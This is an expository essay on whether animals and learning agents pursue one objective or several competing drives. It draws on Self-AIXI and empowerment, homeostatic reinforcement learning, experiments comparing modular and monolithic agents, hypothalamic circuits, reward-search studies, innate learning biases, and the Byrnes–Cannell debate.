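Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI instead predicts what it will do, using a weighted mixture of possible policies called ζ, and picks the action that looks best if it then behaves as predicted. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning may be similar, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Self-AIXI eventually performs as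 well as AIXI under certain assumptions, including that its own policy is in the mixture.

Variational empowerment is an approximation that uses a decoder, a learned guess q about which actions A led to a given outcome S:

E_q = I(A;S) − D[ p(a|s) ‖ q(a|s) ]

I(A;S) is the mutual information between actions and outcomes. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities p of the actions given the outcome and the decoder's estimate of them. The approximation gets closer to the mutual information as the decoder improves.

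Hayashi and Takahashi's argument depends on replacing p with the optimal policy π* and q with Self-AIXI's mixture ζ. The divergence then becomes D[π* ‖ ζ], the gap between optimal behaviour and the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. Self-AIXI closes this gap as it learns, so they conclude that it maximises variational empowerment.

Equating the decoder with the policy is an interpretation. A decoder works backwards from an outcome to the actions that caused it, while a policy works forwards from the past to the next action. The equations the paper cites in support turn the values of actions into probabilities, but don't show that the decoder's probabilities are the same as the policy's. The paper's conclusion says that it "reinterpreted" a term. That term isn't part of the original Self-AIXI agent. The paper adds it with a weight λ, and notes that setting λ to zero gives back the original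 agent.

Even if we accept the substitution, closing the gap doesn't increase the agent's influence. Suppose a rat receives food for pressing a disconnected button, and the only outcome we count is a lamp that never lights. The rat learns to press every time and to predict that it will. The gap is then zero, but the rat still has no empowerment over the lamp. The mutual information remains a separate term in the equation, and learning to predict oneself doesn't raise it.

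AIXI might still seek influence, because influence often helps an agent collect reward. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge this instrumental explanation and want to add an intrinsic one. An agent with an explicit empowerment bonus would have an intrinsic reason to seek influence, but they don't show that AIXI has one.

### One objective, or one form for many

Silver and colleagues treat an animal's body and its reward signal as part of the environment. Hunger, thirst and pain are therefore outside the agent, and the theory takes as given a single number that combines them. A rat with a dozen drives fits this account as well as a rat with one, provided the combination meets Bowling's conditions. Empowerment also fits, since it assigns each state a number that a designer can use as a reward.

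The reward view therefore gives a general form for describing motives, and most sets of drives fit it. Exceptions include drives that the animal cannot compare and drives that have strict priority over others. Vamplew and colleagues believe that real drives don't fit the form. They argue that pain and hunger cannot share one signal, because an animal must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days. That doesn't seem to follow, since a single reward signal can change sharply and immediately with pain and slightly and slowly with hunger.

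Vamplew and colleagues accept that reproduction is the single objective of selection, which produced all the drives. They don't accept that the animal itself has a single objective, because it finds food, sex and company rewarding. Selection may not even favour animals that maximise their own chance of reproducing. Brennan and colleagues describe a population of identical agents in which the environment rewards one action in 80% of generations and another in the remaining 20%. Only agents that take the rewarded action reproduce. An individual has the best chance of reproducing if it always chooses the first action, but a population that does this dies out the first time the environment rewards the second. The population grows fastest if 80% of its members choose the first action and 20% the second, although each member then has only a 68% chance of reproducing on average.

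The claim about abilities is more substantive. It implies that memory and planning don't need their own objectives, and an agent that never developed them in a world where they increased its reward would be evidence against it. But someone who believes in many drives can accept this claim, since hunger and fear are not abilities. A single-objective theory of motives has to name the reward, as Silver and colleagues do when they reward their squirrel only for satiation. That version predicts that a squirrel will act only to keep itself fed, so a mother squirrel that goes hungry to feed her young is evidence against it.

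## Several drives that compete for control

A mother squirrel that goes hungry to feed her young seems to have at least two motives, one for eating and one for looking after her litter. People who hold the multiple-drive view consider this normal because they think an animal has several needs that cannot substitute for one another. Drinking water does not relieve hunger, for example, and a well-fed rat can still die of cold. Each need has its own sensors, brain circuits and point at which the animal has had enough.

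Bodies have separate needs, but people disagree about what the brain does with them. It might combine hunger, thirst and cold into one quantity early on, then learn and act to improve that quantity. Or it might keep them separate for as long as possible and let them compete for control of the body.

### Separate systems in the brain

When the body runs short of energy, AgRP neurons become active in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. According to *Role of hypothalamus function in metabolic diseases and its potential mechanisms*, these neurons increase appetite and reduce the body's energy use. When researchers switch on these hunger neurons artificially, even well-fed mice eat. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that this artificial hunger sometimes overrides thirst, fear and social needs.

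Thirst has different sensors. Some neurons in the subfornical organ, another small brain structure, respond when the body's fluids become too concentrated. When Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) used light to stimulate these neurons in sated mice, the mice sometimes started choosing water again (*Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*). For temperature, *Obesogenic effects of warm temperature involve feeding adaptation* describes separate neurons for cold and warmth in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus.

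The brain also separates eating from drinking beyond the sensors. Federica Fermani, Simon Chang and colleagues found distinct circuits for the two in the central amygdala, Max Planck Neuroscience reports. The amygdala helps an animal associate food and drink with pleasure or aversion.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a mouse eats because it has worked out that eating will increase its control over the world. A mouse with a full stomach gains little control from another meal, yet it eats if the right cells are active. The experiments don't count against the claim that hunger evolved because fed animals have more options.

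The systems can also affect one another long before an animal makes a choice. When researchers activate a large group of the preoptic neurons together, the animal's temperature falls and it eats less. Some pathways from these neurons increase appetite, while others reduce it.

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals, extended the list beyond bodily needs. In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998) he proposed seven emotional systems deep in the mammalian brain, which he named SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. Much of his evidence came from electrical stimulation of animals' brains. Stimulating one site can produce an organised attack, while stimulating another can make the animal flee. Animals will also work to turn some of these currents on and others off.

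Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, disputes that each emotion has its own circuit. She argues that measurements of the brain and body don't sort neatly into one pattern per emotion, and that the brain constructs emotions from more general ingredients. Joseph LeDoux, who studies how animals respond to threats, accepts that they have innate circuits for defence but doesn't think activity in those circuits amounts to a feeling of fear. His objection does little to weaken the multiple-drive view, because a drive can control behaviour whether or not the animal feels it. Barrett's objection is more serious for the emotional drives, but it largely doesn't apply to hunger and thirst. Panksepp's list also includes SEEKING, which energises the search for food, water and mates alike, so a single-objective theorist might welcome it.

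### Reward as a step towards the set points

Reinforcement learning explains how an animal could learn to get more reward, but leaves open why food is rewarding and why it stops being rewarding after a large meal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, answered by reviving Hull's idea that reward comes from reducing a drive. They describe the body by a list of variables H = (h₁, …, h_N), such as blood sugar and temperature. Each variable has a set point hᵢ*. The drive is the body's distance from all the set points together:

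D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome K, such as a meal, is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

With both exponents at 2, D is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. Suppose a rat is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food. Its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If it eats 4 units, only the water deficit remains, so the drive falls to 3 and the rat gets a reward of 2. If it drinks 3 units instead, the drive falls to 4, the lowest it can reach by drinking alone, and the reward is 1. If the rat eats 4 units and then another 4, the second meal puts it 4 units above the set point for food. The drive rises from 3 back to 5, a reward of −2. The same meal can therefore be a reward or a punishment, depending on the state of the body.

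Keramati and Gutkin write that the distance is Euclidean when both exponents are 1, but that setting gives the plain sum of the deficits. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the correct value of 2. Neither setting meets the condition n > m > 1, under which Keramati and Gutkin derive four facts about behaviour:

- a larger portion is more rewarding;
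- food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal;
- food is less rewarding to an animal that also has other needs;
- animals avoid risk.

The Euclidean formula fails when the rat is short only of food, because a unit of food then earns a reward of 1 whether the rat is starving or nearly full. With n at 4 and m at 2, a unit earns 7 for a rat that is 4 units short (16 − 9) and 1 for a rat that is 1 unit short. The rat that is 4 units short also avoids risk, because a certain 2 units of food earns it 12, while a coin toss between 4 units and nothing earns 8 on average. With the Euclidean formula, both options are worth 2.

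Other needs reduce the value of food under both formulas. In the Euclidean example, eating 4 units earned the rat 2, but would have earned 4 if it had not been thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin note that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus, and that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. But Technology Networks' *Mice choose sex over food even when hungry* describes experiments by Korotkova and colleagues in which hungry mice chose contact with the opposite sex over food. This fits the theory if the mice's social need was larger than their hunger, but it would test the theory only if somebody had measured both needs beforehand.

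Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises this reward keeps its body as stable as possible, provided it discounts later rewards. In a world of separate steps the reasoning fits on one line. With a discount γ below 1, and a drive that stays within some limit, the total reward is

Σₜ γᵗ rₜ = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ D(Hₜ₊₁)

The animal cannot change its starting drive D(H₀), so it can increase the total only by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, the total depends only on the body's first and last states, so coming close to starvation in between would not reduce it.

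Because it accounts for looking ahead, the theory can explain why animals respond to a disturbance before it happens, which Hull's could not. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days this effect gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm up before the alcohol could cool them. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because a small deviation now can prevent a larger one later. Yoshida and colleagues suggest a similar reason for fever, in which the body lets its temperature rise to control an infection.

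Other observations required additions to the theory. Thirsty animals will work for water in the mouth but not for water that goes straight into the stomach, even though both relieve the deficit. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that an animal estimates a meal's effect from its taste. To explain why animals overeat rich food, they add a fixed bonus for palatability, independent of the drive. With this bonus, the animal is no longer only reducing its distance from the set points, and the bonus looks very like another motive.

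Nissen's exploring rats are as hard to explain with this theory as they were with Hull's. Yoshida and colleagues treat curiosity as a complement to homeostatic reward, one that could help an agent find what its body needs.

### One learner or four

Keramati and Gutkin combine the needs before their agent learns, since it learns only from changes in D. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an agent does better if it learns about each need separately and combines them only when it acts.

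Their agents lived on a grid with four resources, one concentrated around each corner. Each agent had four internal levels, which started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. A level rose by the amount of its resource in the cell the agent stepped into, and fell by 0.004 at every step. The resources never ran out, but if an agent stayed in one corner, its other three levels fell. Each agent could see its own levels and the three-by-three block of cells around it, and had one life of 30,000 steps to learn in.

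The monolithic agent used one neural network to estimate the long-run value of each possible move. It learned from reductions in the total drive D, with n at 4 and m at 2. The modular agent used four smaller networks, and each learned only from reductions in its own need's drive. At each step the agent added the four estimates for each move and took the move with the highest total. Both agents received the same inputs and had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The researchers chose the discount that worked best for the monolithic agent and used it for both. They scored each agent by the average distance of the four levels from their set points in the second half of the run.

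The agents differed greatly in how much random exploration they needed. Designers commonly make a new learner move at random at first, then gradually reduce the randomness. The monolithic agent scored higher the longer this period lasted, up to the 10,000 steps the researchers tried, while the modular agent's score barely changed. Even with only 1% of its moves random from the start, the modular agent did at least as well as the best monolithic agents. It also reached stable levels sooner, while the monolithic agent overshot the set points before settling.

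Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept its other three levels stable, but the monolithic agent's became unstable and didn't clearly recover.

The same team's *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without added randomness and coped well when the environment changed. They also still met their needs well as the number of needs grew.

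The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that when thirst controls the agent, it takes the agent to places where hunger alone would never have led, and the hunger network learns from what the agent finds there. The second is that each network may have fewer situations to learn about. If each of four levels can be in ten states, there are 10,000 combinations, but a network responsible only for water may be able to ignore the other levels and learn about only ten states.

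A weakness of the 2022 comparison is that the agents had different rewards as well as different structures. With these exponents, each module's drive is the square of its own deficit, so deficits of 3 and 4 add up to 25 across the modules. The monolithic drive is √(3⁴ + 4⁴), or about 18.4. The difference becomes much larger when one level sticks at 20, which is 15 above its set point. If all other needs are satisfied, reducing a deficit from 2 to 1 normally gives the monolithic agent a reward of 3. With one level stuck, the same improvement gives it about 0.03, while the module for that need still gets 3. The monolithic agent may have lost control because its reward had almost vanished, rather than because it had only one network. A fairer comparison would use a single network that learned from the sum of the four squared deficits.

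A single learner can look after several needs. After some tuning, the monolithic agent reliably reached its set points in the undisturbed grid. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, also used one learner, for an agent that needed two resources and suffered from two kinds of fatigue. It learned to regulate its internal state without being told which need should come first. The case for modules is therefore that they learn faster and adapt better, not that they can do things a single learner can't.

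### How drives share one body

An animal has only one body, so even if its drives stay separate while it learns, something has to decide what it does next. The simplest rule gives control to the greatest need. Suppose food and water are ten steps apart, each step makes a rat 0.1 units hungrier and thirstier, and a mouthful of either removes 1 unit of deficit. The rat is at the food, 5.5 units short of food and 5 units short of water. It takes one bite, is now thirstier than it is hungry, and sets off for the water. After one sip it is hungrier than it is thirsty, so it turns back. Each round trip removes 1 unit from each deficit and adds 2, so the rat eventually starves even though neither supply has run out. Researchers call this dithering.

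The same rule can let one drive dominate. If the rat can't find food, its hunger keeps growing, and it searches for food until it dies of thirst, even if there is a stream nearby.

Voting avoids that, but ignores how much each drive has at stake. If a rat's needs for warmth, rest and company all slightly favour staying in the nest, they outvote thirst three to one, even if the rat is about to die of thirst.

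The modular agent adds up the values its modules give each move, so a drive with more at stake has more influence, and a drive with nothing to gain from any move has none. The module for the level stuck at 20 earned no reward whatever the agent did, so it had no lasting effect on the choice of move. But a module whose rewards are on a larger scale will determine the choice more often, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

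Adding the networks' values can even paralyse an agent. Suppose a rat stands at a fork where one path leads to food and the other to water. Each is worth 1 point, and taking one path closes the other for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the hunger network values the food path at 1, the water path at 0 and waiting at 0.9. Waiting scores this highly because the learning rule values each move as if the hunger network alone will choose all later moves. The thirst network's values are the same with food and water swapped. Each path totals 1 but waiting totals 1.8, so the rat waits for ever. Dulberg and colleagues used a grid with no such fork, since the agent could always walk from one corner to another. They suggest that another learner that adjusts each drive's influence might do better than simple addition.

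Real mice seem to avoid both dithering and paralysis by sticking with a choice for a while. Richman and colleagues tested this in an experiment called Buridan's assay, after the philosophers' donkey that stands undecided between food and water. They kept mice hungry and thirsty, then held each mouse's head in front of two equally accessible spouts. One odour signalled that either water or salted liquid food was available, and the mouse's first lick determined which it got. The mice made hundreds of choices in a session.

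The 15 mice took the same reward, food or water, many times in a row and then suddenly switched. This matched none of the three strategies the researchers considered: satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, attending to the greater need until the two were equal and then alternating regularly, or choosing at random. When hunger and thirst were roughly equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. The lengths of the runs of the same choice fitted a constant 6% chance of switching, which implies about 16 choices per run. Thirstier mice were more likely to choose water, but the last choice predicted the next one better than the balance of needs did.

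This is hard to reconcile with an animal that always takes whatever reduces its distance from the set points most. Such an animal would soon start alternating between food and water, which would have taken these mice almost no effort because the spouts were side by side. But persistence is useful when food and water are far apart, so the mice may have brought a generally useful habit into the experiment. Mice that were free to move behaved in much the same way.

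Persistence is also risky. A rat that kept eating when a hawk appeared would probably be killed, so some drives must be able to interrupt others. *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks*, by de Araujo Salgado, Li and colleagues, examines this conflict in animals that had to look for food under threat from a predator. It describes several systems competing to control behaviour through complex networks.

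Richman and colleagues also recorded from many hundreds of neurons at once. In the second before the odour arrived, about 20% of them carried information about the mouse's next choice. These neurons were in many parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus, the midbrain and the frontal cortex. The researchers model this activity as a single state of the whole brain, which drifts at random across a landscape whose shape changes with the animal's needs. In hungry mice, stimulating the thirst neurons made a switch to water more likely but didn't guarantee it. Mice then continued to choose water for at least 10 seconds after the stimulation ended.

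This brain-wide state indicates which need the mouse is about to serve, not how well off the mouse is overall. It looks more like the outcome of a competition between drives than something the mouse is trying to increase, though a single-objective theorist might see it as the missing common quantity.

### Whether the distance is itself a single objective

The single-objective theorist has a better argument, which is that drive, D, combines all of an agent's needs into one number. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises reductions in D keeps its whole body stable. They also propose that drive is equivalent to surprise in the free energy principle. If so, hunger and thirst would be two aspects of a single tendency to stay in the states that are normal for one's species.

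That is mathematically correct, but D doesn't predict anything until somebody supplies the set points. The free energy principle had the same difficulty with the rat in the dark room. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and exponents as quantities that evolution determines. There is one set point for each need, so the list of them contains much of what a multiple-drive theorist wants to say about the rat.

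The exponents also determine how far one need can stand in for another. By Euclidean distance, a rat that is short of 3 units of water and 4 of food is as badly off as a rat that is short of 5 units of food and no water. That is plainly wrong if a food deficit of 5 is fatal. With n at 4 and m at 2, the drives are 18.4 and 25, so the single large deficit counts as worse. As n increases, the result depends more on the largest deficit and less on the others. A single number can therefore reflect the fact that water doesn't cure hunger, but only if someone builds that fact into the formula.

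Dulberg and colleagues judged both agents by the same overall score, and the modular agent, which never learned from a combined reward, did better. An observer could accurately predict much of its behaviour by assuming that it minimised its total distance from the set points. That would be an as-if description, since none of its four networks learned to reduce the total. The result would carry more weight if the agents' rewards had matched.

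The theorist can fairly point out that the modular agent adds up four values just before it moves, and so still produces one number. The remaining disagreement is about whether animals combine their needs in the reward they learn from, in the values they attach to actions, or only in the final choice. Yoshida and colleagues cite ample evidence that signals about the body's state reach the dopamine neurons, which are thought to teach the rest of the brain about reward. This suggests that some combining may happen early. Dulberg and colleagues reply that it isn't clear the brain uses a common currency at all. Recordings from individual dopamine neurons in hungry and thirsty animals could help decide between these views. A shared reward signal should respond to relief from either need, while modular learning would require at least some neurons that respond to food but not water, or the reverse.

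## Innate biases and why evolution would install them

Selection favoured both hunger and thirst because rats that ate and drank left more descendants, whether a rat's brain combines the two drives early or late. Yet no known animal has a single desire to leave as many descendants as possible, with eating, drinking and mating only as means to that end. Even people, who can understand this aim, mostly don't share it, and many use contraception.

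The usual explanation is that reproductive success, or fitness, arrives too late to guide behaviour. A rat cannot try two diets and compare how many grandchildren each one brings. Nor can it sense its own long-term survival, as van Gerven pointed out. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides concluded more generally that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An animal acts on tendencies that helped its ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those tendencies still help.

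Selection can build such tendencies around any signal that is easy to detect and was associated with fitness in the past. Sweetness is one such signal, since most sweet things a wild rat finds contain sugar. In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats would learn to work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) treats the same problem as one between an employer, natural selection, and an employee, the individual. Selection can fix what an individual wants but not what the individual does, and each side has only part of the relevant information. Over many generations, selection can establish that food is good for rats, but only the rat can find out where tonight's food is. A rat that likes food for its own sake uses both pieces of information. One implication is that people will sometimes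 have fewer children to get other things they want.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this argument into an experiment. They separated fitness, which scores an agent's whole life, from reward, which the agent learns from as it goes along. For a given agent, the optimal reward function is

r* = arg max over r of E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the history of a life spent learning from reward r, F is the fitness of that history, and E averages over the environments the agent might be born into. Fitness is one of the candidates for r, so the optimal reward cannot do worse than fitness. The experiments tested whether another reward could do better.

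The first world was a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After drinking, the agent had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function gave a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

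Many of these functions beat every reward that distinguished only between hungry and fed. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Although selection was for eating alone, all the functions that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent drank so much that it didn't eat enough.

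The second world had two boxes of food, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening a box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than other hungry states. The agent therefore played with the empty boxes and already knew what to do when food appeared. An agent with the best fitness-based reward had to learn this from scratch. It mostly stayed beside one box, while the first agent ran back and forth and ate from both.

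The largest difference appears in a later experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A bird lives in a grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. A worm is invisible until the bird reaches it, and the bird does not remember which corridors it has just checked. The candidate rewards combined eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The table shows how many worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 environments.

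| What the bird found rewarding | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a large bonus for actions it had not taken recently | 408.7 |

The bird whose only drive was to eat did far worse than one with no drives, because it kept expecting worms where it had found them before and got stuck.

These results show that selection for one thing can favour creatures that want something else, but not whether those creatures should have many specific drives or one general one. The thirst penalty resembles a specific drive, but the bonus for neglected actions does not involve worms and might work in many other worlds. The researchers chose which features the reward could depend on, so the search could only find drives they had thought of, and they left out empowerment. Repeating the search with empowerment included would be a good test of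 the single-objective view.

### Why the gap closes for an agent without limits

The extra rewards helped because the agents had short lives, poor memories or simple ways of learning. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who had reached the same conclusion theoretically. The economists argued that an individual who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only descendants, but anyone else can benefit from valuing intermediate things such as food and sex.

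Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by letting the bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, it moved at random whatever its reward. With eight steps, it could find a way to reach and eat a worm from anywhere in the grid, and no reward did better than a reward for eating. Between those depths, the bonus for neglected actions helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

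In the version where the bird couldn't see the worm, the bonus made up for much, but not all, of its missing memory. A bird that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate 0.115 worms per step, while the forgetful bird with the bonus ate 0.075. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

Real animals are very far from that condition. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* lists varied environments, changing environments and short lifetimes as three kinds of problem where other rewards should be particularly useful. Most animals face all three. A species that became clever enough to plan for descendants would also keep its old drives until selection removed them, which could take a very long time.

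*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) also simulates births and deaths. The rewards that evolved depended on the food supply. Too much food stopped evolution, while sparser food and food that periodically moved led to smaller rewards for movement. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food. This suggests that selection tunes a drive more precisely the more its errors reduce the number of descendants, so we should expect some innate wants to be quite crude.

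### Rats, chicks and newborn babies

Animals also have innate biases in what they learn. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that flashed and clicked whenever they licked it. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or lithium chloride and gave others an electric shock. Afterwards they tested the rats' reactions to the taste separately from their reactions to the light and noise.

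| What followed the drink | Flavoured water | Water with light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Rats avoided it | Rats mostly kept drinking |
| Shock | Rats mostly kept drinking | Rats avoided it |

A learner without biases would have connected each punishment with everything that came before it. The rats behaved as if they assumed that food causes illness and that pain comes from things they can see or hear. Earlier experience could have taught them this, but in 1982 Gemberling and Domjan found a similar pattern in one-day-old rats, using texture in place of light and noise.

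The bias also differs between species. In 1971 Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail water that was both blue and sour, then made them ill. The rats later avoided sour water but not blue water. The quail avoided both, but blue more strongly. This may be because quail find their food by sight, although that explanation is post hoc.

Taste aversion is strong evidence that animals are not general learners that form all associations equally easily. But an animal with a single motive could have the same bias, because the bias concerns what causes illness, not what the animal wants.

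Filial imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees soon after hatching, comes closer to a drive. The object is normally its mother, but Konrad Lorenz's goslings followed him instead. In 1985 Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn exposed chicks to either a rotating red box or a stuffed jungle fowl. The chicks at first preferred whichever they had seen, but over the next day their preferences shifted towards the fowl, even in those that had seen only the box. Researchers later found that the head and neck mattered most, and that a stuffed polecat, which is a predator, attracted chicks about as well as a hen did. Chicks therefore seem to have a crude attraction to animals with heads, which directs them towards something worth learning about.

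Human babies may have something similar. In 1975 Goren, Sarty and Wu moved a simple drawing of a face in front of 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow it than to follow a scrambled face or a blank shape. Maurer and Young found a weaker effect in 1983. Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1991 with babies in their first hour and broadly confirmed the result. They also found that the preference for following faces declined during the second month.

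What the babies prefer is less certain. Researchers in Padua found that newborns also like non-face patterns with more detail in the upper half, so a general taste for top-heavy patterns might explain part of the effect. The evidence for a preference before birth is weaker than the evidence for one just after birth. In 2017, researchers reported that fetuses turned towards face-like patterns of light shone through the mother's abdomen, but other researchers found serious problems with the experiment's methods.

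### How much bias an animal needs

A general argument suggests that every successful learner has some bias. Suppose a rat meets three new kinds of berry, each either safe or poisonous. If all eight possible combinations are equally likely, any method of guessing gets 1.5 berries right on average, even one based on everything the rat has ever eaten. A rat that avoids red berries because the last red one made it ill gains in worlds where colour goes with poison, but loses just as much in worlds where the opposite is true. David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, showing that no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other when averaged equally over all possible worlds. His result is one of several known as "no free lunch" theorems.

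The theorem depends on weighting all worlds equally, including the huge number that have no order. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives simple worlds more weight, so an agent that prefers simple explanations does better than one that doesn't. Some assumption is necessary, but it could be a single, very general one.

The better argument for specific biases is that they make learning faster. Suppose a rat falls ill and ten things it did or noticed beforehand are equally suspect. From each further trial it learns only whether it becomes ill again, which is at most 1 bit, so it needs at least four more trials to identify the cause (log₂ 10 is about 3.3), and any of them might kill it. A rat that already suspects the one new taste can learn from a single illness. But it will learn slowly or not at all where colour is the only warning, as the rats with the blue water did.

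The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that the genome also limits how much innate knowledge an animal can have. Van Gerven illustrates this with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing the target of each connection would take some 58,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million (100 million letters at 2 bits each). The same list for the human neocortex, which has about 20 billion neurons and as many as 150 trillion connections, would take around 5 quadrillion bits, more than 800,000 times what the human genome can hold.

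The genome is too small to hold a complete wiring diagram of the brain, so it must contain rules for growing one instead. Zador believed that such rules could still produce much innate ability, since many animals can walk or hunt soon after birth. But someone who prefers general learning can use the same size limit to argue that detailed innate knowledge must be rare.

### Byrnes and Cannell on human motives

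Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who both study the brain for what it suggests about AI, disagree about how many human motives are innate. Byrnes set out their differences in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* and inserted Cannell's replies. But both think that the cortex and several other large regions are general learning systems, and that the hypothalamus and brainstem add innate circuits. Byrnes guessed that a full description of a person's innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, and Cannell found that reasonable.

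Cannell believes that a few general signals drive most motivation from infancy onwards: learning to predict, valuing information and seeking empowerment. He thinks curiosity is innate and closely related to empowerment, and that fun probably follows from the two. He mostly accepts that selection favoured such motives because they approximate empowerment, which tends to increase fitness. But he thinks children learn to want status. An infant learns to control its limbs, then discovers that its parents' beliefs also affect what happens to it. The same learning signal leads it to try to control those beliefs too.

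Byrnes agrees that people who set out to empower themselves would stay healthy, make friends, learn skills and save money, but he doesn't think this explains why people want those things. An infant cannot work out which actions will give it more options later. Adults often increase their influence without meaning to, as when someone with a quick temper gains a reputation that deters others. Byrnes holds that people want fun or status as ends in themselves. When they do want power, they can learn to want it because it helps them get other things they want. He likes money, for instance, because he has used it to get other things he likes.

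The argument about infants is stronger against an exact calculation of empowerment than against Cannell's approximation. A baby can wave its arms and learn which movements have effects without predicting its adult life. Fear of heights is harder for Cannell to explain, because a baby that had to learn about cliffs by experiment might not survive. Byrnes accepts that this fear approximates empowerment, but questions what that description adds. One could equally say that it approximates fitness, or simply that it stops people from falling off cliffs.

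Byrnes also gives innate detectors a larger role. He expects them to be crude, partly because he thinks some 25,000 genes are too few to build a proper detector for something like a tree. He says the face detector responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and a mouse's detector for approaching birds responds to a dark blob expanding overhead. Cannell suggests that a simple detector like these becomes active at the same time as a concept the cortex has learned, and that the correlation lets the brain attach an innate response to the concept. He applies this to sexual attraction. It also seems to fit the chicks that are drawn to anything with a head and neck.

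Byrnes and Cannell also disagreed about why people like pictures of landscapes with water and trees. Byrnes suspects a simple innate response that once steered people towards good habitats, since learning by trial and error that a habitat is bad can be fatal. Cannell thinks such views are attractive because they offer information, but the two disagreed about whether a river seen from the same window for three years still offers any. Byrnes concedes that neither theory sharply predicts what people will hang on their walls, so this example does little to decide between them.

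Even Cannell doesn't derive every human motive from empowerment, since he makes exceptions for sex and for some of the instincts behind altruism. Byrnes adds raising children and helping relatives to the exceptions, because these can use up a parent's options for decades. The mother squirrel that goes hungry for her young therefore doesn't distinguish their views very well.

Status separates them better, because Byrnes thinks the desire for it is at least partly innate. Psychologists have asked a similar question, whether animals explore only because exploring has led to food. Singh and colleagues describe evidence against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much about its benefits, and exploration stays rewarding without further pairing with food or other bodily rewards.

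An experimenter could apply the same reasoning to status by raising young social animals so that signs of deference from others never brought them food, space or safety. Each animal would then choose between two rooms. In one, companions defer to it at random, whatever it does. In the other, they ignore it, but it has a lever that reliably controls a light. An animal that seeks only influence should choose the room with the lever, because it can't control the deference. An animal with an innate liking for status should often choose the room with deference, even though deference has never brought it any other benefit. The experimenter would have to test adults too, since an innate drive can appear late, as the sex drive does.

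## Agents that set their own goals

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about which human motives are innate, but people also pursue goals that nobody would put on a list of innate drives. In 2014 Bruce Masters, an Englishman, held the Guinness record for visiting the most pubs, with 46,495. It's hard to see what innate need visiting them met, or how it gave him more control over his future.

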